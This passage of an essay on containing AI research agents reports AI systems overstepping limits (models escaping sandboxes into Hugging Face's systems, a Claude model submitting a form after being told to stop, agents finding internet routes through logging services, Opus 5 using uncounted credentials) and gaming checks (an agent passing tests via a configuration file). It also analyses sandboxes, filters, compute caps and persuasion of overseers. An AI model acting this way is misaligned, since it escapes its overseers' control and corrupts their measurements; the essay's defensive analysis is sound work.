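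Farahbakhsh and colleagues let the agent run the whole search in their system, AgentDiscover. It keeps all past ideas and candidates in a database, and the agent decides what to look up and which idea to pursue. One task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. With Claude Opus 5 and $25 of model calls, AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles. The best of the four other systems, EvoX, reached 1,098 and had not improved on that after spending the full $118. EvoX can change its search strategy during a run, but only within limits its designers set.

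The agent's freedom does not fully explain this result, because agents also direct the search in CORAL, which reached only 1,148 cycles and did worse than EvoX. Farahbakhsh and colleagues think their advantage over CORAL comes from better handling of the agent's context, including regular restarts. A long conversation costs more at every step and tends to keep the agent following its earlier reasoning. When progress stalled, a fresh agent with the same database was more likely to find an improvement. Some of the forgetting that Bengio and colleagues want for safety may therefore also help research, as long as the results are kept.

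These were single runs, which is a good reason to be cautious about them. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks, varying the number of separate starts and the number of steps after each start. The ranking of the strategies changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was the best with 40.

Letting an AI edit code can also be less useful than running a good conventional algorithm. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) used the AutoResearch project to compare ways of tuning a small language model on a fixed compute budget. When limited to a fixed set of settings, language-model agents consistently lost to conventional optimisers. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had difficulty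 keeping track of what they had already tried, while the conventional methods lacked the agents' knowledge of machine learning. A hybrid of the two did best, even though its language model had only 0.8 billion parameters.

### Can an external filter supply the judgement?

A developer who does not fully trust the proposing system might put a filter between it and the executor. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this cannot work in general. They prove, under common cryptographic assumptions, that there can be models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also describe settings in which no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even with more computing time than the model uses. They conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, because its intelligence cannot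 be separated from its judgement.

Ball and colleagues apply this to Scientist AI, arguing that a second system that checks proposed experiments might miss a dangerous one even if it were more powerful than the first. If the first system is trustworthy, they see little need for the second. They also question using Scientist AI as a guardrail for an untrusted agent, because the guardrail would have to be about as intelligent as the agent, and people might as well use it instead of the agent. Finally, they suggest that taking an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is.

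The proofs show that a filter can fail, not that it usually will. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The proofs rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but a developer could still find one that is useful for a particular model and a narrow set of experiments.

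The argument against a second check seems too quick. An honest system can propose a dangerous experiment because it would be informative, so the second system has to look for danger even when there is no deceit. Guardrails for untrusted agents also have a practical use, because companies may deploy such agents whatever safety researchers advise. The last objection has more force in research, where people run experiments because they cannot predict the results. A cautious guardrail that blocks anything it is unsure about would also block some of the most informative experiments.

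LawZero's 2026 paper puts more weight on how the predictor is trained than on what a filter can catch. Bengio and colleagues argue that causing serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, and that very few possible predictors would do this by accident. Their main result has the form

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, for example, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is small because dangerous coordination is rare, and that C is small because training never rewards the consequences of a prediction.

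This partly answers Ball and colleagues, since it tries to build good judgement into the predictor itself. But the guarantee doesn't cover adversarial queries, which are the subject of the proofs about prompts, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover the safety of any agentic system that developers build around the predictor, such as an automatic research loop.

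The argument about coordination may be weaker for a research loop as well. It concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, but an executor runs each program as soon as the guardrail approves it. One wrong approval could therefore cause such harm if the program can reach something valuable. Most program-search evaluators do not try to judge whether a program is safe to run, because they are designed to measure performance. Peng and colleagues restricted what their evaluator reported back so that programs could not leak the hidden test data through error messages. However, they ran the programs without an operating-system sandbox, so a harmful program would have had whatever access the evaluator's machine allowed it.

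## What a sandbox constrains

A sandbox makes certain results impossible for every program inside it, so unlike a guardrail, it doesn't depend on predicting whether a program will do harm. In the terms of the collapse argument, it shrinks O(E), the set of results that permitted commands could produce. The limits that stop harmful programs also stop some useful experiments.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the boundary around a very large group of sandboxes, run by a service of the same name that Amazon uses to train coding agents by reinforcement learning. Each training task gives a model a description of a software fault and a sandbox containing the code. The model stays outside the sandbox and sends in commands. When it finishes, the training program copies out its changes, applies them in a second sandbox and runs tests there to calculate the reward. A research agent's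 sandbox may also have to hold whole training runs, but its boundary has the same parts.

### Files and processes

An isolated file system gives a program its own copy of the files it needs, so the program cannot read a colleague's private data or overwrite the code that scores it. Every Sandman sandbox starts from an image, a snapshot of an operating system with the task's software already installed. The service deletes the sandbox after use.

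Controlling which files leave the sandbox also protects the measurements. One of Amazon's earlier agents used a test-configuration file to get past the tests, so the training program now excludes such files when it copies an agent's changes out of the sandbox.

A sandbox limits research because the agent starts with only what somebody has put in it. The agent can't look through old logs or shared data, and its own notes disappear with the sandbox unless another program saves them. This loss can be serious, since Ning and colleagues found that agents made less progress without a record of earlier results.

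Reusing a sandbox saves time, but the previous job may have left changes behind. Yan and colleagues point out that the usual commands for undoing changes to code do not restore the whole environment, which includes installed packages and running programs. They therefore compare a used grading sandbox with a record of its original state. On one set of tasks, only 8 of 64,199 checks indicated that a fresh sandbox was needed, compared with 23.7% of checks on another set. The checks would miss changes to anything outside the record.

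Process isolation keeps a program from interfering with others on the same machine. Sandman uses containers, which share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Yan and colleagues do not claim that this protects against a malicious program on the same machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which separates programs more strongly, but on Amazon's cloud this would require either whole physical servers or virtual machines inside other virtual machines. Another option, gVisor, only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outgoing traffic, so using it to strengthen process isolation could weaken the network restrictions.

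Someone also has to make sure that processes end. If a training program cancels its request for a sandbox at the wrong moment, the sandbox can start even though nothing will use it. In one stress test, 5,904 sandboxes remained until a general clean-up at the end. Sandman now tracks each request until it has deleted the sandbox. But some research processes need to keep running after the agent ends its turn. A rule that killed every process at that point would have ruined Safdar and Saadeldin's experiments.

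### Network access

Blocking outgoing traffic protects other people's systems and keeps a program from sending out private data. It probably also hinders research more than any other restriction. An agent without a connection can't download a package, fetch a public data set, look up a paper or ask an outside model to grade its answers. Nobody has measured this effect well, and the offline run in RSIGym was too small to settle the question.

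Even code that looks self-contained may depend on the network. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference patches, the accepted solutions to a set of software tasks, under several conditions. The pass-or-fail result changed for 15 of them, including 11 when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Those 11 are only about 2% of the tasks, but a model could go unrewarded for correct work on them. Before training starts, Amazon's software now checks that each reference patch passes under the chosen conditions and that an empty patch fails.

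Developers can wrongly believe they have blocked the network. In one check, Yan and colleagues found that all six sandboxes labeled "no outgoing traffic" could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the necessary rules. Sandman now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules.

Incoming traffic matters too. In another check, an unrelated program on the cluster could run commands inside sandboxes that had no outgoing access. It could have changed the files in a grading sandbox and thereby changed the reward. Callers now need a token for the specific sandbox they want to use. With both sets of network rules, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, which is a small drawback compared with losing internet access.

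### Credentials and quotas

A program with a password or access key can do whatever that credential allows, often on machines outside the sandbox. Amazon's sandboxes contain no key to the cluster's control system. The network rules also block the cloud's metadata service, where programs on a rented machine can often obtain temporary credentials. Even the account that Sandman uses to create and delete sandboxes is not permitted to create network policies.

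Without credentials, an agent can't submit a job to a cluster or pay for an outside model. Developers usually solve this by keeping the key outside the sandbox and routing the agent's requests through a service. In Sandman, model calls go through a proxy outside the sandbox. This works better than giving the agent a key and a written rule about its use, which failed with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in PostTrainBench.

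Quotas limit how much of a machine a program may use at one time, whereas a spending cap limits its total use. Quotas mainly protect other users. In RSI Arena, for example, a quota that tied memory to GPUs could have kept one agent's jobs from blocking another's.

Amazon reserves all the processor time and memory that each sandbox may use, which guarantees that they are available, but most of what it reserves goes unused. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, programs used on average 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory reserved for them. In two of the four groups of training runs, the sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model's next action.

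Limits on individual sandboxes also don't protect everything the sandboxes share. One evaluation requested sandboxes so quickly that it disrupted the service that admits new jobs to the cluster and affected other people's work.

### The price of three million sandboxes

Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. Yan and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. The figure depends on whether one divides the cost of shared machines by processor use or by memory.

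This estimate uses list prices and covers only three of the four groups of runs. Part of the cost would remain without isolation, because the tests have to run somewhere. But the runs used earlier, less secure versions of Sandman. Only one of the three groups had the outgoing network block on every sandbox, and none had the later protection against unwanted callers. The estimate also leaves out the engineers' time, which must have been considerable, since Yan and colleagues document 41 operational problems.

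Isolation didn't slow training much either. Yan and colleagues traced the delays in one group of runs and three experiments. Waiting for a sandbox to work in took at most 0.9% of each training step's time, and waiting for a fresh grading sandbox took another 4.5–6.8%. Failures could be more disruptive. In the fourth group, 12 of 39 runs had trouble getting new sandboxes, although the other 27 got one on 99.7% of attempts.

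The sandboxes themselves seem cheap. The larger burden is probably the engineering work and the research that isolation delays or prevents. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that meeting stricter standards for its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure, but that describes a much larger burden than a surcharge of a few percent.

### Sandboxes with a permitted service

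OpenAI adopted those standards after models it was testing got out of their sandbox in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Gold reported for CNN in *What went wrong* that OpenAI had allowed the models very limited network access so they could install software.

A sandbox that permits any outside service is only partly closed, because its safety also depends on that service. The developer may not have written the service or know all its faults. If one of those faults provides a way out of the sandbox, that way out is in O(E) even before a model finds it.

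By late August, OpenAI had narrowed some permissions, removed several internal applications and strengthened the isolation of its riskiest work, according to SiliconANGLE. But in September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline, and the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced later that month that its frontier models would train without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages that replaces it. The models can still use browsers and write code, but only inside this environment. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation.

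A stored collection may be enough for teaching a model to browse, but a research agent would lose more by relying on one. The collection contains only what somebody saved, so it won't include a paper from last week, and the agent can't use it to query a live database.

The most awkward connections to remove are those that help people supervise the work. After the July incident, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents OpenAI had set to look for weaknesses found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one of these services. OpenAI says it has since installed patches and tightened the network rules. Removing the services would close such routes completely, but OpenAI's staff would then know less about what the models were doing.

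Anthropic made a similar change about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. It had found cases of Claude models acting on real websites in unintended ways, including one that submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. Dropping a public test directly hinders research because the laboratory can no longer compare its results on that test with everyone else's.

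Neither company appears to have gone as far as an air gap, which physically separates a data centre from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that this would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, "in Iowa" or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, cites both Adler and an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that training draws on many different tools and that thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments. The engineer still called sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

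### What has to cross the boundary

Even a sandbox without internet access needs some traffic. Research is useful only if materials can go in and findings can come out.

| What crosses | Direction | Why research needs it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | In | Models need examples to learn from | It may be private, or include text that misdirects the agent |
| Packages | In | Most experiments build on existing software | Code by strangers runs inside the sandbox |
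| Results | Out | They show whether an idea worked | A fault or a trick can produce a false score |
| Code | Out | Other researchers need to repeat and extend the work | It may later run with wider permissions |
| Checkpoints | Out | The trained model is often the point of the experiment | Somebody may connect the model to powerful tools |
| Written conclusions | Out | People use them to decide what to do next | Readers may act on a mistake or a deception |

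A sandbox can misreport even the simplest result, such as whether a command succeeded. The version of Sandman that Amazon used in October could report a failed command as successful if the message arrived in two pieces. Yan and colleagues don't know how often this happened.

These items also differ enormously in size. A score with four decimal places carries about 13 bits of information. A checkpoint with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. A researcher can check whether a score is plausible, but nobody can work out everything a model might do by reading its weights.

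Developers can therefore gain some safety by keeping checkpoints inside the sandbox for as long as possible. RSIGym's training service gives the research agent only the name of a checkpoint, which is enough to test the checkpoint or compare it with others. This postpones the problem until the research succeeds and somebody wants to use the model.

### After the model leaves

Isolation limits side effects while an experiment is running. It does not limit the consequences of using what the experiment produced.

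Suppose a laboratory trains a model in a sandbox with no network connection, and the run changes nothing outside. A month later, the laboratory gives the model an email account and permission to edit the company's code. The weights are the same, but the model's affordances are much wider. The sandbox tests measured only R(s, E), the outcomes the model could reach in the sandbox, and not R(s, E′), the outcomes it can reach in the new environment E′.

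Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect surprises at this stage. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but different behaviour in use. A user can also turn a system without goals into an agent by adding code around it. Both problems can arise even if nothing went wrong in the original sandbox.

Companies routinely widen their models' affordances. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized it in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During research, the models work behind several layers of isolation. Once a model is in internal use, OpenAI staff can give it access to the internet, workplace messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that risk rises at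 this point and that the company then relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. It also concludes from what happened in July that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models.

### Acting through readers

Written conclusions are the hardest thing to isolate, because people have to read them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a sandboxed system can act through its operators, and they cite an informal test that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reported in 2002. He played an AI in a sealed computer, and another person played its guard. They exchanged only text, but in each of the first two trials the guard eventually agreed to let the AI out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so the trials are weak evidence about how persuasion might work or how often it would succeed.

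A research agent's readers are waiting for its recommendations and intend to act on them, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone to do something unusual. If the agent reports that a certain data set makes models more honest, a researcher may use that data to train the company's next model, with permissions and processors that the agent never had.

The strong claim that intelligence provides its own affordances is most convincing for the reports an agent writes. Better reasoning can make a report more persuasive, whether or not it is true. The sandbox has no effect on this unless it restricts what the agent may write. A laboratory could accept only scores in a fixed format, but it would then lose the explanations that help people judge the work and build on it.

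Repeating an experiment before acting on its result is a better safeguard, and in machine learning this may only require running the same code in a fresh sandbox. Repetition catches false results but not bad reasoning. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, six failures led one agent to declare a detector impossible. A second run might have confirmed those failures without showing that the conclusion did not follow from them.

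## What a compute limit constrains

An experiment's code can be copied freely, but repeating the experiment takes as much processor time as the first run. Safdar and Saadeldin counted access to the cluster among their agent's affordances. Of everything they gave the agent, this was the most like a chemist's reagents, because somebody has to supply the processor time and every experiment uses some up.

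### Processor time as an affordance

Processor time stays scarce when experiments are code, because a GPU running one job is usually unavailable for another. It is also easy to count, since a scheduler records how many processors each job held and for how long. The agent has to get it from whoever owns the chips. An agent with internet access and a means of payment could rent more, so a compute limit also depends on the sandbox and on who holds the credentials.

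Running experiments tends to cost far more than running the agents that plan them. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system for autonomous post-training research and reports the cost of a four-day campaign. The jobs held GPUs for 3,086 hours, which would cost about $10,800 at a typical rental price of $3.49 per hour. Running the agents' models made up only 9% of the roughly $11,800 total. In a more extreme example from *ComputeWise* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents use GPUs, one run used about $2 of tokens and held about $520 of GPU time.

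AI companies also seem to use most of their research compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only about 10% for the final training runs of its public models.

A GPU-hour is an imprecise measure of compute because some chips do much more in an hour than others. Safdar and Saadeldin's total, for example, combines hours from several generations of chip. A cap on the number of calculations would be more precise, but a scheduler can't measure that number just by timing a job.

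### How a cap works

RSIGym, Meng and colleagues' platform, enforces its spending cap at two points. It checks that the agent has money left before carrying out a request, and it stops a training run if the money runs out partway through.

The second check is necessary because a job's cost may be unknown at the first. Suppose an agent has $40 left and starts a training run that would cost $60. The run passes the first check because the balance is above zero, but the platform stops it two thirds of the way through. The agent may be left with only the last checkpoint, if the program saved one. An agent that had looked at its balance would have planned a shorter run. In RSIGym, an agent can look up its balance at any time, and each call also reports its cost.

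Parallel jobs can exceed a compute limit even when the platform checks the balance before starting each one. If an agent with $40 left starts five $30 jobs at once and the platform records costs only when jobs end, all five pass the check. A platform can prevent this by setting aside each job's maximum cost when it starts, or by charging for jobs as they run and stopping them when the balance reaches zero.

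Huang and colleagues combined several limits in RSI Arena. An agent holding 16 GPUs all day would use 384 GPU-hours, so it could use up its budget of 1,000 in less than three days. The budget did not guarantee that GPUs would be free. Ten agents with 1,000 GPU-hours each were allowed 10,000 in total, but 64 GPUs running for six days can supply only 9,216, of which the agents used 6,905.

The program that enforces a cap has to be outside the code that the agent can edit. If the training program contained the line `max_hours = 8`, an agent could change the 8 to 80. It could also edit the timer so that an hour of training appeared as six minutes. An agent might even disable the cap without intending to cheat, by removing the timing code as unnecessary while trying to speed up the program.

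Ning and colleagues faced this directly because one of their three tasks was to train an image classifier as fast as possible. A separate script, not the training program, timed each trial. The agents could use GPUs only by submitting trials through one tool. The tool first checked the code for syntax errors and excessive size, so trials with these faults used no GPU time. In another task, the harness rejected any run that went more than five seconds over its training limit. It allowed this margin because a program can't stop halfway through a training step.

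Even a well-protected compute cap limits only the usage it measures. RSIGym's budget applied to the platform's services, but the agent's container also held credentials for the agent's own model, and calls made with those credentials did not count toward the budget. Opus 5 found this gap in the run that Meng and colleagues excluded.

### Getting more from the same hours

A skilled agent can't raise its compute limit, but it can fit more training within it. With 8 GPU-hours, an agent can do 16 half-hour training runs. If it makes the training program four times as fast, each run takes seven and a half minutes, and 8 GPU-hours is enough for 64 runs. The agent can also keep to 16 runs and do four times as much training in each.

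Speeding up the program also uses some of the budget, since the agent has to test its changes. At the faster rate, 16 runs take 2 GPU-hours, so the agent could spend up to 6 on the improvement and still complete as many runs as it would have without it. If it spent 2, it would have enough left for 48 runs. The improvement helps less if the agent needs only a few runs, and an agent that tries and fails can do fewer runs than if it hadn't tried.

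Eight GPU-hours is a realistic budget for an agent run. *AgentSSL* (2026), which tests whether agents can use unlabelled data, allowed 8 GPU-hours per run on its smaller data sets and 15 on its larger ones, where each candidate takes longer to test.

Agents often waste part of their compute. *ComputeWise* tested eight models from leading companies on a simulated GPU, which replays the timing and results of real training runs without using a real one. Because the right answer to each task was already known, *ComputeWise* could measure how much of the GPU time had helped to reach it. Without special help, the models used only 52% of their GPU time for work that the answer needed. Eliminating all the waste would therefore not quite double the useful work they could do in the same GPU time. A busy GPU can be doing useless work, so a company can't detect this waste just by checking whether its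 GPUs are running.

The system that runs the experiments can also waste compute. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that ran over a thousand agent sessions at once. To test a program, an agent had to reserve a GPU, and at one stage every GPU was reserved, with about five more requests waiting for each. But the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, because each reservation also covered preparatory work on CPUs. After the system was restarted with this work moved outside the reservation, along with several other changes, the same GPUs tested 3.6 times as many programs per hour. Adding more agents would probably just have made the queue longer, although *CompoundingKernel* did not test this by varying their number.

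These gains eventually run out. If a training program already uses half of what a chip can do, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit when AI can improve only one part of an algorithm. If half the running time is in a part that the agent can't speed up, the whole program will never be more than twice as fast. To go further, the agent has to change the method itself or learn the same thing from a smaller experiment.

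### The price of a small experiment

Ning and colleagues' study gives a good idea of what small experiments cost. The table shows their upper bounds on GPU time, which they calculated mostly from the time limits. I converted these to dollars at *Athanor*'s price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, but their H100s may have had a different price.

| Task | Limit or typical length of a trial | Trials | GPU-hours, at most | Cost, at most |
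|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the error of a very small language model | 10 minutes of training and 10 of evaluation on eight GPUs | 1,500 | 4,000 | $14,000 |
| Train a somewhat larger language model | 90 minutes on eight GPUs | 200 | 2,400 | $8,400 |
| Train an image classifier quickly | Ten repeats of about 26 seconds on one GPU | 97 | 10 | $35 |

A trial therefore cost at most about $9 in the first task, $42 in the second and 36 cents in the third. These figures exclude the agents' tokens and the work of setting up and calibrating the tasks.

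Under a cap on total GPU-hours, adding agents mostly makes the research faster and has little effect on the number of trials completed. In the first task, a single agent completed 2.26 trials per hour and ten specialist agents completed 18.15. Each trial had its own eight GPUs, so the ten agents also used GPU time roughly eight times as fast.

A trial that exceeds a limit uses compute without producing a valid score. Knowing the limits helped the agents avoid such trials. Agents that could see the record of earlier experiments exceeded the evaluation time limit in 19% of trials, compared with 61.5% for agents that could not.

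Ning and colleagues say that this kind of research works only if results come back quickly and cheaply enough to influence the next trial, and they chose their tasks accordingly. Most other experiments with research agents have also used small models or short runs. This probably makes compute look less important than it is, because the tests rarely include problems that need very large experiments.

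### When small runs predict large ones

An agent with a small compute budget can still study a large model if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Suppose it wants to know whether a new training method will help in a run of 10,000 GPU-hours. Testing the old and new methods at full size would take 20,000 GPU-hours, while testing both at 1, 10 and 100 GPU-hours would take 222.

Those small tests might show the new method ahead by 8%, then 6%, then 4% as the tests get larger. An agent that looked only at the smallest test would recommend the method, but the trend suggests that its advantage would shrink to 2% at 1,000 GPU-hours and disappear at 10,000. Testing at several sizes is a much better use of 222 GPU-hours than repeating the smallest test, but the prediction still relies on the trend continuing for two more steps.

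Small runs are most useful when the effect changes smoothly with size and the agent can measure it at several sizes. The training methods in Chen and colleagues' study carried over to somewhat larger models, but several of the settings that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent chose did not transfer to a different data set.

Some improvements also seem to matter much more at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms made pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over four years, these rates would compound to a factor of about 5 for small models and 39 for the largest. A researcher who could test only small models would have found some of the most valuable improvements disappointing and might have discarded them.

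An appendix to the paper gives an extreme example of this problem, in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the compute available for training. Beyond that level, however intelligent the researchers were, they could not improve the model's capabilities until that compute grew. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI development works exactly like this, but the example shows why success with small runs may not carry over to larger ones.

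### How much compute can labour replace?

Economists have a standard way to describe how well one input can replace another. Here it provides something that the comparison between skill and permissions lacked earlier, a common unit. Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the research labour of people and AI systems, and F the resulting research effort. Then

F = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

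The weight a determines how much compute matters compared with labour at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without more of the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

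Suppose compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weights, and labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The table gives some other cases.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
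|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

In the first row, research effort can never exceed twice its starting level, however much labour grows, so a developer who capped compute would also firmly limit the speed of research. In the last row, the same cap would slow research but still let it accelerate enormously.

The three rows differ little when labour rises only tenfold. Even if the formula is right, we would therefore learn little from an experiment with a few more agents about what would happen with a few thousand times as many.

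### Two estimates from the same data

Few people doubt that experiments need compute. A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter said in reply to a comment that the question is how much it matters. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

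The method relies on prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company should buy more compute for each employee, and the increase should be larger if compute and labour are good substitutes. The strength of this response is measured by σ. The first version of the model gave an estimate of about 2.6, which would make compute and labour excellent substitutes.

The second version counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. As a company's largest models grow, each near-frontier experiment needs more processors, so the same research compute allows fewer experiments. This version estimated an elasticity of −0.1. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

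The two versions differ because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The largest training runs grew so quickly that each one cost more even as the price of a calculation fell. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they did so because compute was cheap, they were substituting it for labour, but if they did so because they needed large experiments despite the rising price, the experiments and labour were complements.

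The second version also allows for small experiments predicting the results of large ones. If an agent can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu treat this ratio as constant, so it doesn't affect their estimate. It would matter a great deal if AI agents became steadily better than people at learning from small runs.

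The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but their ratios differ by a factor of 27.

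The assumption especially weakens the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the model has accounted for training compute, only the number of employees can still respond to prices. The estimate of −0.1 therefore provides very little information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

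The first estimate isn't very secure either. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.6 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 rather than above it. The uncertainty is large enough that the true value could be exactly 1. At 0.89, with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort by a factor of about 7. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Cunningham, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

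### Davidson's case against a tight bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) came out a few months before these estimates. In it, Tom Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve AI software could keep accelerating without new hardware. He objects to borrowing σ from other industries, as Epoch did when it cited a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing. With equal weights, that figure would mean AI software could never progress more than about six times as fast as it does today on the same compute.

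Davidson finds any ceiling below a tenfold speedup in software progress implausible. His best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, software could progress up to 32 times as fast, and at 1 there would be no ceiling. He expects limited compute to have little effect early in such an acceleration but says it could well stop the acceleration later.

One of his better arguments is that the economic estimates come from modest changes, typically a factor of about two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could increase research labour by a factor of many thousands. Nobody has tested the formula over anything like that range, which is an equally good reason to distrust a low ceiling and a high one.

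He also points out that those estimates count extra workers but not smarter ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, though eight guesses are weak evidence for the exact figure. Their answer fits the experiments with research agents, where choosing better experiments often mattered more than adding GPU time.

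Davidson argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same processors. This is the same effect as the 64 runs from an 8-hour budget, at the scale of a whole company.

A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that the number of these the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, and that progress in algorithms didn't slow down. That is a fair reply to the view that progress depends strictly on the number of such experiments. But the largest runs grew throughout those years, and this growth may be what made the new algorithms valuable, so we can't tell from this history what would happen if a cap stopped it.

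The weights deserve more attention in this debate, because a small error in them can matter as much as the disagreement about σ. Davidson calls them less important and sets them equal. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the weight on compute should match its current share of research spending. If that share is two thirds instead of half, the ceiling at the lower end of his range falls from 32 to about 8, and at nine tenths it is below 2.

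### Can capable models outrun the bottleneck?

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking more directly how much research effort increases each time models become slightly more capable. If the increase is large enough, progress could keep accelerating without additional labour or compute from outside.

They measure capability on Epoch's index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their rough calculation requires each extra point to add at least 15% to research effort. In a survey they use, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, which comes to about 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The true figure is probably lower, because they think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and because a faster engineer doesn't speed up every part of research.

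This suggests that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the threshold is uncertain too, and the authors think the benefit per point has been rising. A fixed amount of compute for experiments could lower that benefit again. If engineers already write code faster than the cluster can run it, a better coding model adds very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper on a similar question, leaves experimental compute out of its model and acknowledges that it can't determine when a shortage would prevent an acceleration.

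AI agents that do research also need processors to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code) grew a hundredfold in six months. A cap on all compute would therefore limit both the experiments and the number of agents. If only experiments were capped, a company could still add agents, which would then compete for the same GPUs.

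The best evidence would come from changing labour and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each, and note that this would be cheaper with AI labour than with people. A company could, for example, compare one agent with ten, at both 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours. Meng and colleagues tested only part of this, since they doubled the budget but kept to one agent, and none of the runs spent all its money. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

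### What still fits under a cap

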